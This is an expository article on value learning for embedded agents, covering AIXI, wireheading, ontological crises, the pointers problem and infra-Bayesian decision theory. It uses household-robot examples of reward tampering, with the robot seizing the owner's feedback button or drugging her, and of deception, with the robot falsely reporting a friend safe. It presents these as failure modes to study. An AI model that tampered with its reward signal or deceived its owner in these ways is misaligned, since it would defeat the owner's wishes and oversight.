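# How agents can learn values when they are part of the world they model

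## The standard model of an agent, and what changes when the agent is inside its world

Value learning means finding out an agent's values, usually a human user's, in order to act on them. AI safety researchers study it because human goals are too numerous and complex for anyone to write down in a form that a machine could safely pursue, so the machine has to learn them. Mathematical work on the problem mostly starts from a model in which the agent is separate from its environment and the two exchange signals. Robots, people and programs on servers do not fit this model because each is part of the world it is trying to understand, as is the person whose values it is trying to learn.

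A household robot's camera is an object in the house, and a tea towel can cover it. The robot's memory is on a drive that its own arm can reach. Its owner, whom it ought to serve, lives in the same house and taps a button on her phone when something pleases her. The standard model of an agent leaves out nearly all of this, but it is still useful for many purposes.

### Histories, policies and expected utility

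In each cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$ and the environment returns a percept $e_k$. For the robot, these are a motor command and a camera frame. The history so far is the string $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_ke_k$. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history.

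The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it considers possible. After each percept, it updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each environment's probability by the probability that environment assigned to the percept, then rescaling so that the total is one. A utility function $u$ represents what the agent wants by giving each history a number for how good it is. The expected utility of a policy is the average of $u$ over all histories, weighted by their probability under that policy, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by feedback, each percept consists of an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward, and utility is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones counting for less.

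Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple example. In each cycle the agent picks 1 or 2 and receives that number as its reward, but every time it picks 2 the interaction ends with probability one half. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Always picking 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t} = 1$. Always picking 2 doubles each reward, but the reward of cycle $t$ arrives only if the agent has survived $t$ coin flips, so this policy is worth $2\sum_t 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t} = 2/3$, which is less than always picking 1.

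### AIXI, the ideal case

AIXI is this model with every limit on computation removed. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter presents it as a complete mathematical definition of an intelligent agent. Most theoretical work on the subject is still defined by its agreement or disagreement with AIXI. AIXI has four ingredients.

Its hypotheses are all the programs that take actions as input and output percepts. These programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

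Its prior is the Solomonoff prior, which gives each computable hypothesis a weight that falls exponentially with the length of its shortest program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the weights by imagining that the universal machine runs a random program written by coin flips. The flips produce a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a program ten bits shorter weighs 1,024 times as much. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, but no program that fits the data gets weight zero, however long it is.

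AIXI then updates by eliminating every program that, given the actions AIXI has taken, would have output percepts different from those AIXI has received. The remaining programs keep their relative weights.

The last ingredient is planning. AIXI considers each action, each percept that could follow, the best reply to that percept, each percept that could follow the reply, and so on to the end of its lifetime at cycle $m$. The whole agent fits on one line:

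$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine and $q$ ranges over programs. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The innermost sum adds up the weights of the programs that would produce a given history, which includes both the past and an imagined future. The bracketed term is the reward still to come in that history. The outer sums average over what the agent cannot control, and the maxima that alternate with them optimise over what it can.

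This agent's predictions have a proven error bound. The mixture of all programs gives any sequence of percepts at least $2^{-\ell}$ times the probability that a program of length $\ell$ gives it, so its total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that program's by at most $\ell$. This holds whether or not the real world is computable. The guarantees for the agent's actions are much weaker. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the known optimality results all assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, and that one of them (AIXI earns the most expected reward if the world really is a draw from its prior) nearly restates the definition. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023) adds an obstacle that no improvement to the agent can remove. Suppose that in one environment action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad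 one, and that in another environment the reverse is true. The agent has to choose before it can learn which environment it is in. Because of such irreversible transitions, called traps, AIXI cannot be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy in every computable world.

Hutter's description of AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible depends on his definition of intelligence. In his slides *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (2016), he defines an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all environments, with simpler environments given more weight, and AIXI is the agent that maximises this quantity.

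No program can compute AIXI. Hutter also describes a version limited to programs of length $l$ and running time $t$, but its computation time grows as $t\cdot 2^l$, which is infeasible even when $l$ is only a few hundred bits. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains the wrong kind of agent. They don't object that it can't be run, since a theory can explain something without being a runnable program.

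### What the robot lacks

*Embedded Agency* is the standard statement of that complaint. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller. He is a Cartesian agent, modelled as separate from his environment and connected to it only by actions and observations. The term refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she models and tries to change. The household robot is also embedded, and it lacks at least four things that the definition of AIXI assumes.

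One assumption of the standard model is a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts, while each has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The robot has nothing like this private tape, because its drive is a physical object like any other in the house. The laws of physics also don't determine whether the camera, the cable or the charging dock belongs to the robot or to its surroundings. If the owner buys a second robot with the same software, the second robot in effect makes the first one's decision too, so there is no longer a single output channel.

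The missing boundary also makes choice harder to define. AIXI's formula treats an action as a free variable that the agent can set to anything, but the robot's action is a fact about a machine in the house it is modeling. If the robot knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not open the window, then the probability that the room gets cold given that the robot opens the window is zero divided by zero. The robot therefore cannot compare opening the window with leaving it closed.

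The Cartesian framing also changes how Occam's razor applies. As Kosoy observes, AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis as a map from its own actions to its own percepts, whereas physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple, not its equations for the colour values at points on a person's retina. A Cartesian robot has to find a short program for its camera frames. That program must combine the physics of the house with a rule, called a bridge rule, that picks out the camera's data from everything else going on there.

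AIXI also has a channel for values, the reward, which is part of its percept. Hutter puts it there because humans will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate what is good and what is bad. But the robot's reward starts as a button press on a phone, travels as a radio signal and ends as a number on the drive, and the robot can interfere at every stage. For a capable reward-maximiser, taking control of the button is a better strategy than working out what the owner wants. Demski and Garrabrant call this wireheading. In a related thought experiment, the delusion box, the agent has a device that lets it write its own observations.

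Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over whole histories and prove that an optimal policy still exists. This removes the reward button, but the robot's utility still depends only on what has passed through its own sensors.

An agent inside its world also cannot hold a complete model of that world. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, and AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is bigger than any environment it models. The robot's model is stored on a drive inside the house. A complete model of the house would have to include the drive and the model stored on it, which would in turn include the drive, and so on without end. The true house is therefore not among the robot's hypotheses (learning theorists call such a problem nonrealizable), and the optimality results for actions no longer apply.

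Finally, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as an agent whose policy no event in the environment can overwrite, much as nothing in a video game can rewire the player. The robot's policy, by contrast, is a pattern of bits that can be changed by a power surge, a software update, or the robot's own screwdriver. A robot that can reach its own code can also improve it, but then it needs some way to tell an improvement from a change of goals.

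Researchers have proved less of this than the confident tone of the literature suggests. Demski and Garrabrant call their survey informal, and Wyeth and Hutter remark that researchers usually assume, without proof, that the obvious embedded version of AIXI would fail. That version treats actions and percepts as one sequence and predicts all of it with Solomonoff's method. Wyeth and Hutter show that in a world where each percept merely copies the action before it, some sequence of actions keeps the predictor from converging on the right answer. But an adversary has to choose that sequence, and nobody knows whether the agent would produce it. They also show that rescaling the predictions so that they always sum to one lets the predictor learn every deterministic computable environment. The case against the Cartesian model is therefore mainly conceptual. The model has no place for facts such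 as the panel on the robot's back, but this does not prove that every agent built on the model goes wrong.

### Learning someone else's values

The idea that an agent might learn its utility function goes back at least to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Demski and Garrabrant explain his starting point with a small change to the robot. A reward-maximiser picks the plan it expects to make the button report a high number. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximiser, scores each plan's predicted outcome with its current utility function. That function gives the plan "steal the phone and hold down the button" a low score, which removes the incentive to wirehead.

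Someone still has to supply the function. Dewey's answer is to let the agent be uncertain about it. The designers write down a prior over candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence between them, and the agent scores a history $h$ by

$$\sum_u P(u\mid h)\,u(h),$$

the average verdict of the candidates, each weighted by how probable the history makes it. The robot might begin unsure whether its owner prefers a tidy desk or an untouched one, and shift its weights when she spends an hour looking for a letter. All the difficulty now sits in $P(u\mid h)$, that is, in what the owner's behaviour is evidence of.

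In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that a machine could work out what its operators meant and remain indifferent to it, just as people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. The builders therefore have to design the machine so that what it learns about its operators' intentions changes how it rates outcomes. Soares considers training a system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and also having it identify the operator in its model of the world and infer her preferences from that part of the model.

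One of his examples, adapted here to include the robot, shows why histories are the wrong thing to have preferences about. The owner has a friend who must go into hiding. The robot can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous and spend the money saved on making the owner's life more pleasant. Either way, it tells her that the friend is safe, and she believes it. The second option is better judged by what she sees and hears, but almost nobody who knew the facts would prefer it. Her values concern the friend himself, who appears in her observations and the robot's only as a report.

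If a utility function should not be defined over a private stream of observations, we need to know what it should be defined over, and whether one agent can learn another's utility function in those terms. A definition is of limited use if this learning fails, and the literature describes three ways it might.

A learner has a perverse incentive when it can score better by changing the values it should be learning, or the evidence about them, than by serving them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people want nothing except the drug. A robot that has correctly identified its owner as the source of value could still find that giving her the drug is the easiest way to satisfy her. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, sets out conditions under which some types of agent have this kind of incentive, and constructs an "indifferent" agent that does not.

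A malign hypothesis is one that makes good predictions but contains an agent that uses those predictions to steer the learner. The Solomonoff prior gives weight to every program, including those that simulate intelligent beings. Demski and Garrabrant argue informally that any sufficiently rich space of hypotheses will contain some that behave as adversaries.

A learner has a mistaken boundary when it misidentifies which part of the world is the agent, and so learns the goals of the wrong thing. The robot has to distinguish its owner from the furniture, the television and its own reflection before it can learn what she wants. Object recognition that works well on average is not enough. If the robot identifies its owner by checking for a face in the camera frame, a photograph of a smiling face will pass the test, and the robot will be back to wireheading.

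## Utility functions over things the agent does not observe

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example of an agent that cares about something it does not perceive. Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. Like the robot owner's friend in hiding, the person she wants to save is known to her only through reports. A utility function of her observations must give the same value to a world where the mosquito nets reach a village and one where a thief sells them, if Alice's experiences are identical in both, down to the letter of thanks.

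*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the general problem "value ontology". An ontology is the set of things and states that someone uses to describe a world or a utility function. AIXI's ontology for values contains only its own percepts, whereas Alice's has to contain people with malaria.

### Averaging over what the observations leave open

The usual repair keeps a function of observations but turns it into an estimate. Let $x$ be the full state of affairs, $U(x)$ its utility, and $d$ everything the agent has done and observed. Given a prior over $x$ and $d$ together, define

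$$U'(d)=\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid d],$$

the average utility of the states of affairs that might lie behind the data.

Suppose the household robot cannot climb stairs, and its utility is the number of clean bedrooms on the floor above. Each of the two bedrooms is clean with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Each has a dust sensor wired to a light downstairs, which is green with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.3 if it is dirty. Each light is therefore green with probability $0.5\cdot 0.9+0.5\cdot 0.3=0.6$. A room with a green light is clean with probability $0.45/0.6=0.75$, and a room with a red light is clean with probability $0.05/0.4=0.125$. So $U'$ is 1.5 for two green lights, 0.875 for one of each, and 0.25 for two red ones. Weighted by their probabilities (0.36, 0.48 and 0.16), these values average 1, the number of clean rooms the robot expected before it looked.

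The same equality holds for every policy, so $U$ and $U'$ rank policies identically. Painting a bulb green also gains the robot nothing, as long as its prior reflects that painting a bulb doesn't clean a bedroom. This repair would be enough if the task were only to choose the best policy under a given prior, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists three problems with it.

Efficient learning algorithms need assumptions about the structure of the utility function. $U$ might satisfy them easily because it just counts rooms, but $U'$ also depends on the prior. If both sensors might come from the same faulty batch, the value of one light depends on the other light and on every light the robot has seen before. Whether $U'$ still has a usable structure depends on the prior over $x$, so we cannot determine this from a theory that mentions only $d$.

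The repair also breaks the guarantees that learning theorists care about most. They judge an agent by its regret, meaning how much less reward it gets than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Kosoy gives a small example, adapted here to the robot. A cleaning machine upstairs has a switch with two positions. One position cleans the room and the other spreads dust, and the robot does not know which is which. This time there are no lights. The robot can flip the switch every round, so no mistake is irreversible. A round is worth 1 if the room is clean and 0 if it is dirty, except for the first round, which is worth 1/2. The reward of round $n$ has weight $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is below one.

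Every round is worth 1/2 under $U'$ whatever the robot does, so the total is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ and the robot has no regret. A robot that knew the right position would actually earn $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$. For $\gamma=0.9$, the two totals are 5 and 9.5. A robot can therefore have zero regret for $U'$ without learning to clean a room. The expectation averages over a universe in which one position works and a universe in which the other does, whereas a regret guarantee concerns the single universe the robot is in.

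The remaining problem, which matters most for value learning, is that the owner's version of $U'$ and the robot's have different domains, because she observes sights and sounds and the robot observes camera frames. No natural prior covers both kinds of observation, and without one it makes no sense to ask whether the robot's preferences agree with hers.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

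The alternative is to define utility on the states of a model of the world. But an agent that learns may discover that its model is wrong. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental, and perhaps do not appear at all, its goal may be undefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent must resolve before it can plan.

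His method works on finite models. Each model has a list of hidden states, a matrix $T^x$ for every action $x$ that gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ that gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The actions and sensors stay the same when the model changes. Below, 0 denotes the old model and 1 the new one.

The agent looks for a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction, which de Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Good maps let either model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the sensor readings should match as well. De Blanc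 measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure $D$ of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and picks the maps that minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(His printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, so the dimensions don't match. The terms here follow the description in his text.) The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that $\phi$ maps it to.

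He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The best of ten runs of a simple search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third squares. The right end keeps utility 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

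The fit is looser than this answer suggests. An agent that starts in the middle of the five squares and steps right reaches square four. Predicting this move through the old model with de Blanc's matrices gives square four a probability of only 0.36, and gives the right end 0.50. The test is also easy, because the agent can see the state it values. If it had instead wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, perhaps because of a radiator there, the same $\phi$ would give utility 1 to the new fourth square and 0.496 to the middle one, wherever the radiator is. The map depends only on the structure of the two models, so the agent's reason for wanting a state does not affect the translation.

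De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it is not computationally tractable for large models. He proves no theorem about it, and he leaves replaced sensors, different time steps and continuous models to others. The corridor example shows that a translation procedure can exist, but it gives little reason to trust one to translate from atoms to quantum fields.

### When the old model is in someone else's head

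De Blanc's agent has access to both of its models, but a robot that learns its owner's values has to translate from her model, which it cannot inspect, to its own. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. He replaces the human with an ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule, maximises expected utility and is separate from her environment, so that none of the difficulty comes from human irrationality or embeddedness.

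Most variables in this reasoner's model are latent, meaning she infers them rather than observing them. Trees and other people are latent because only light reaches her eyes. Her utility is a function of the latent variables themselves, not of her estimates of them. She can also value the happiness of people she has never thought about, because her model covers them implicitly.

A latent variable exists only as part of a model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If a machine learning her values adopts her model of the world, it will predict badly. If it uses its own, better model, her utility function loses an input, because that model contains no ghosts. Asking her to rank the machine's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, because she would have to predict their effects with her own model. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, could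 not have ranked genetic engineering, because they had no concept of it.

Her behaviour is also a poor guide to her utility function. She may care about people whose happiness her choices never affect, and even unlimited data about those choices would not reveal how much.

Wentworth thinks some variables are easier to match across models than the ghosts are. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a quite different model could notice that examining one tree helps to predict others. He gives no general rule for finding such matches, and his argument is informal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) proves a more definite result for a narrower task, inferring what a human values from feedback that depends on the human's beliefs. The machine can use a substitute for the human's exact belief model if a linear map takes the substitute's features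 to the human's in a way that fits those beliefs, and if the substitute meets a further completeness condition, but someone still has to find such a substitute.

### Rewards on hidden states

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes to attach a translation to every hypothesis from the start. It begins with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with hidden states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent receives only an observation. De Blanc's finite models are similar. Kosoy's ontology is a looser version called an infra-POMDP, which allows a set of probability distributions instead of specifying just one. The robot's ontology might describe each bedroom as clean or dirty and have a single rule about dust, that a clean room left alone overnight is dirty by morning with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

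A full environment is then a refinement of the ontology. It has more detailed states, exact probabilities, and a map from each detailed state to a state of the ontology. Its probabilities and observations must agree with the ontology's. For example, from any detailed state mapped to "clean", the total probability of waking up in states mapped to "dirty" must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. One refinement might track every grain of dust, and another only the humidity and the dog. The reward is a function on the ontology's states, say 1 per clean room each day, and utility is the discounted sum of these rewards. When the robot changes its mind about physics, it moves to another refinement and uses the new map to apply the same reward function.

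This is a definition, so it does not show that a suitable refinement exists for the real world. It also does not make the labels correct, because two refinements can predict the same camera frames but label different rooms as clean.

Hidden rewards are also harder to learn. When rewards are visible, ruling out traps removes the best-known obstacle to learning, but the switch upstairs involved no trap and the robot still could not learn to use it. The theory of partial monitoring covers such problems in detail for settings where the learner's actions have no lasting effects. The learner chooses an action and suffers a loss it does not see, and the signal it does see may or may not carry information about that loss. The theory classifies which regret bounds are possible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* includes extending it to worlds with states among its open directions.

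Kosoy had already proved a positive result for a restricted class of rewards. She defines an instrumental state as a complete account of how the world would respond, and with what probabilities, to anything the agent might do from now on, so two situations that no experiment could tell apart are the same instrumental state. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states. It must be continuous, and the reward for a lottery between two states must be the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities. She proves in her first theorem that these are exactly the rewards an agent can estimate by experiment, using a procedure that ends with probability one and gives the right answer on average.

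The answer is about the state at the start of the experiment, which the experiment may ruin. If the robot has someone open a bedroom door to check for dust, the dog gets in, so the robot has to keep the door shut and check only occasionally.

Her second theorem bounds the regret of an agent that sees which state it is in but does not yet know what the state is worth, like a robot that must sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. The theorem assumes that there are no traps and that the experiments have a bounded expected length. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as the cube root of $1-\gamma$, while the comparable bound for visible rewards shrinks as the square root. When $1-\gamma$ is one in a million, the two bounds are a hundredth and a thousandth, ignoring constants and logarithms. She left the case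 of hidden states to later work. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) reports that its exploration method outperformed existing ones in small test environments, some of which had rewards the agent could not observe.

Instrumental rewards leave out some things that people care about. Wentworth mentions hoping that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. If no experiment the agent could run would reveal whether this is true, an instrumental reward cannot depend on it. Kosoy herself raises the example of a robot bodyguard that ought to block a bullet with its body. If the robot observes only a blank after its destruction, then all futures in which it is destroyed are the same instrumental state and get the same reward, whether or not the person it was protecting lives.

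### Ontologies that rule nothing out

A general ontology on hidden states can express these values, but it may exclude things that could really happen. If the robot's ontology fixes the accuracy of a dust light at nine in ten, the light is green with probability at most 0.9 on any occasion. No refinement of the ontology then describes a bulb that is stuck on green, although real bulbs do get stuck. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questions whether the real world should be expected to conform to an ontology that only reflects what some agent happens to value. It proposes that ontologies should be undogmatic, meaning that every possible pattern of observations, in response to every possible course of action, should fit at least one refinement.

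It is easy to make an ontology undogmatic if that is the only requirement. If the ontology allows any relation between rooms and lights, it excludes no observations, but the lights then carry no information and the robot is back with its unlabelled switch. If the ontology makes the light match the room by definition and leaves both free to change in any way, it is also undogmatic and the reward is learnable, but the robot then values a green light. Kosoy therefore looks for undogmatic ontologies in which the reward is learnable in a natural class of environments without traps, but does not reduce to a function of observations.

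Kosoy shows that such ontologies exist with an example that uses the instrumental states themselves as the ontology, a completely uncertain initial state, and any instrumental reward. In 2023 she did not know whether a finite ontology could also satisfy all three conditions. She later added a note to the agenda that links to a way of constructing many examples, including finite ones. These examples do not give a general characterisation of such ontologies, or show that any of them resembles the one in which a person values clean rooms or healthy children.

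Each of these ontologies is still tied to one agent, because it includes that agent's actions and observations. The owner has different eyes and hands from the robot, and the robot's successor may have different sensors from either. For the robot to take on her values, it needs terms that apply to both of them and would still apply if physicists replaced their list of fundamental objects. Kosoy later proposed the set of computations that the universe runs as a candidate for a single domain that could serve every agent and survive a change of physics.

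## Beliefs held as sets of probability distributions

The universe is too big for an agent to model completely, even when the agent's beliefs are about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for nonrealizable problems like this one. A hypothesis in their theory is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set.

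### Why the true world is never among the hypotheses

As Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP, an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. One reason is the limited space on the robot's drive. Another is computing power, because the robot has to work out what each of its hypotheses predicts and then compare them, which takes more computation than any one hypothesis does.

Self-reference causes trouble too. If the robot consults a model of the house before deciding whether to open the window, and then does the opposite of what the model predicts, the model cannot be exact.

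Other agents raise the same difficulty. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may have to lie outside it. In that case, if both players learn well, at least one has ruled out the other's strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a natural class that contains strategies able to learn to do well against all its members. It remains open, despite some progress with reflective oracles, idealised devices that let equally powerful agents reason about each other.

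A learner that does well under all its hypotheses can fail badly when none of them is true. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example, adapted here to the robot. The robot can charge at a free dock or at one that wastes a unit of electricity a day, and only the wasted electricity matters. It also notes each day whether the hall light is on. Under every hypothesis it considers, a fresh flip of a biased coin decides this each day. One possible policy is to use the wasteful dock for as long as the light alternates between on and off, starting with on, and the free dock ever after. A coin soon breaks the pattern, so under every hypothesis the policy wastes little more than two units on average. But in a house where a timer makes the light alternate this way, the policy wastes a unit every day.

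Choosing the best policy under a prior does not remove the danger. In another example from the same post, the observations spell out a message in Morse code saying that the agent will get a long run of rewards if it keeps taking the action that reduces its reward until a certain date. The date passes without a reward, and a new message gives a later date. Under some priors, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps complying for a large part of its life. This requires a contrived prior, but no hypothesis in the example contains a trap.

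Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent can only use distributions it can compute, so it is unjustifiably certain that the world is no more complex than those distributions.

### Credal sets and the worst case

A world too complex to model can still have simple features. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) considers a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, while the others follow no rule. Wyeth and Hutter's copying world has this form, with the agent's actions as the bits that follow no rule. The hypothesis "every second bit is a copy" is the set of all distributions under which the copying is certain. Averaging over this set would not be equivalent, because the average is a single distribution, which commits the agent to definite odds for bits it knows nothing about.

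A credal set is a non-empty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains their limits. Neither condition costs anything, because adding mixtures and limits to a set does not change its worst case. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the members, which means that it assigns them no probabilities. It chooses the policy

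$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[L],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the credal set and $L$ the loss. Writers on the subject often picture an adversary who picks $\mu$ to hurt the agent. The adversary is only a way of expressing caution about what the agent cannot quantify.

Suppose the robot must bet on one side of a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and it loses 1 if it is wrong. In the worst case, a bet on heads wins with probability 0.3 (when $p=0.3$) and a bet on tails with probability 0.4 (when $p=0.6$). If the robot instead flips a separate fair coin to choose a side, it wins with probability $\frac{1}{2}p+\frac{1}{2}(1-p)=\frac{1}{2}$ whatever $p$ is. The worst expected losses are 0.7 for heads, 0.6 for tails and 0.5 for randomising, so the robot should randomise, and even odds are the best choice. A Bayesian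 who thinks all values of $p$ in the range are equally likely bets on tails because she expects to win with probability 0.55, but she wins with probability only 0.4 if $p$ is 0.6.

An infra-Bayesian agent has many such hypotheses $M_1,M_2,\ldots$ and a prior that gives them weights $\zeta_1,\zeta_2,\ldots$ It minimises

$$\sum_i \zeta_i\,\max_{\mu\in M_i}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[L],$$

so it averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each of them. Suppose the robot gives weight one half to the hypothesis about the range and one half to the hypothesis that $p$ is exactly 0.3. A bet on tails now scores $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0.3=0.45$, while randomising still scores 0.5. The more informative hypothesis is enough to make the robot stop hedging.

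Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a household robot to illustrate why such hypotheses are useful. Ordinary probabilities describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. People are harder to describe this way, partly because they react to what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis can therefore give exact probabilities for the objects but only a set of possibilities for the people.

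### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets cause a problem when evidence arrives. Suppose the house has either the old boiler or the new one, and the robot has no probability for which one it is. The old boiler's warning light comes on with probability 0.9 on any day, and ignoring it leads to a loss of 2. The new boiler's light comes on with probability 0.1, and ignoring it leads to a loss of 10. Waking the owner leads to a loss of 5 in either case. On days when the light stays off, there is no loss.

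Before the light comes on, the robot calculates that ignoring it would cost on average $0.9\cdot 2=1.8$ with the old boiler and $0.1\cdot 10=1$ with the new one, so 1.8 at worst. Waking the owner would cost 4.5 at worst, so the robot plans to ignore the light. If the light then comes on and the robot conditions each distribution on this in the usual way, ignoring the light costs 10 at worst and waking the owner costs 5, so it wakes her. It has dropped its plan even though nothing unforeseen has happened, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency. This happens here because conditioning discards the information that the light was unlikely to come on with the new boiler.

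The remedy is to leave out the rescaling step of Bayes' rule. After the light comes on, the old boiler's distribution keeps a total weight of 0.9 and the new boiler's distribution keeps 0.1. The comparison is again between 1.8 and 4.5. These unscaled distributions are called contributions, which assign outcomes non-negative weights that sum to at most one.

The weights alone do not always keep the robot to its original plan. Suppose the new boiler also leaks on days when its light is off, at an average cost of 5. Those days have probability 0.9, so they add 4.5 to the new boiler's expected cost whatever the robot does about the light. With this addition, ignoring the light costs 5.5 at worst and waking the owner costs 5, so the best plan is to wake her. To stick to this plan, the robot has to remember the 4.5 even when the light is on. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains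 that Kosoy and Appel attach a number to each weighted distribution to represent what the agent expects in the histories it did not enter. Updating then agrees with the plan made at the start, although the agent still has to compute that number.

An ultracontribution is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that is also downward-closed, meaning that lowering any weight in a member gives another member. If losses are non-negative, lowering a weight never raises an expected loss, so the additional members do not change the worst case. For the coin, with weight $h$ on heads and $t$ on tails, the ultracontribution consists of all non-negative pairs with $h\le 0.6$, $t\le 0.7$ and $h+t\le 1$. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, beliefs are ultracontributions, and an operation called the bridge transform extracts from them which computations the universe runs.

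### When the environment predicts the agent

Contributions also help with environments that predict the agent but that the agent cannot fully predict. In Newcomb's problem, a powerful predictor called Omega lets the agent take either the first of two boxes or both. The second box holds \$1,000. The first holds \$1,000,000 if Omega predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Agents who take only the first box get \$1,000,000, yet causal decision theory recommends taking both because the money is already in place.

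In Newcomb's problem, loss can be measured as the shortfall from the largest conceivable prize, \$1,001,000, in thousands of dollars. If the hypothesis leaves Omega's prediction open without linking it to the agent's choice, the worst case for either choice is an empty first box. Taking one box then loses 1,001 and taking both loses 1,000, so the agent takes both. To express that Omega is never wrong, the hypothesis should also give weight zero to any history in which the prediction and the choice differ. Such a history contributes no loss, so it is never the worst case. Taking one box now loses at most 1 and taking both loses 1,000, so the agent takes one.

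For a single game with known rules, it is fair to object that whoever wrote the hypothesis put the answer in by hand. Kosoy replies that the interesting case is an agent that has to learn the rules by playing repeatedly, where ordinary reinforcement learners can fail to reach the best reward in games of this type. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* states a theorem that connects the best policy for such a representation with the best policy for the original problem, provided the problem is pseudocausal, which roughly means that Omega's behaviour cannot depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

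Newcomb's problem with a transparent first box violates the condition. Omega fills the box only if the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. If Omega leaves it empty, the agent never sees a full box, so nothing it does can contradict the prediction, and the worst case is an empty box under any policy. The condition holds if Omega sometimes fills the box by accident.

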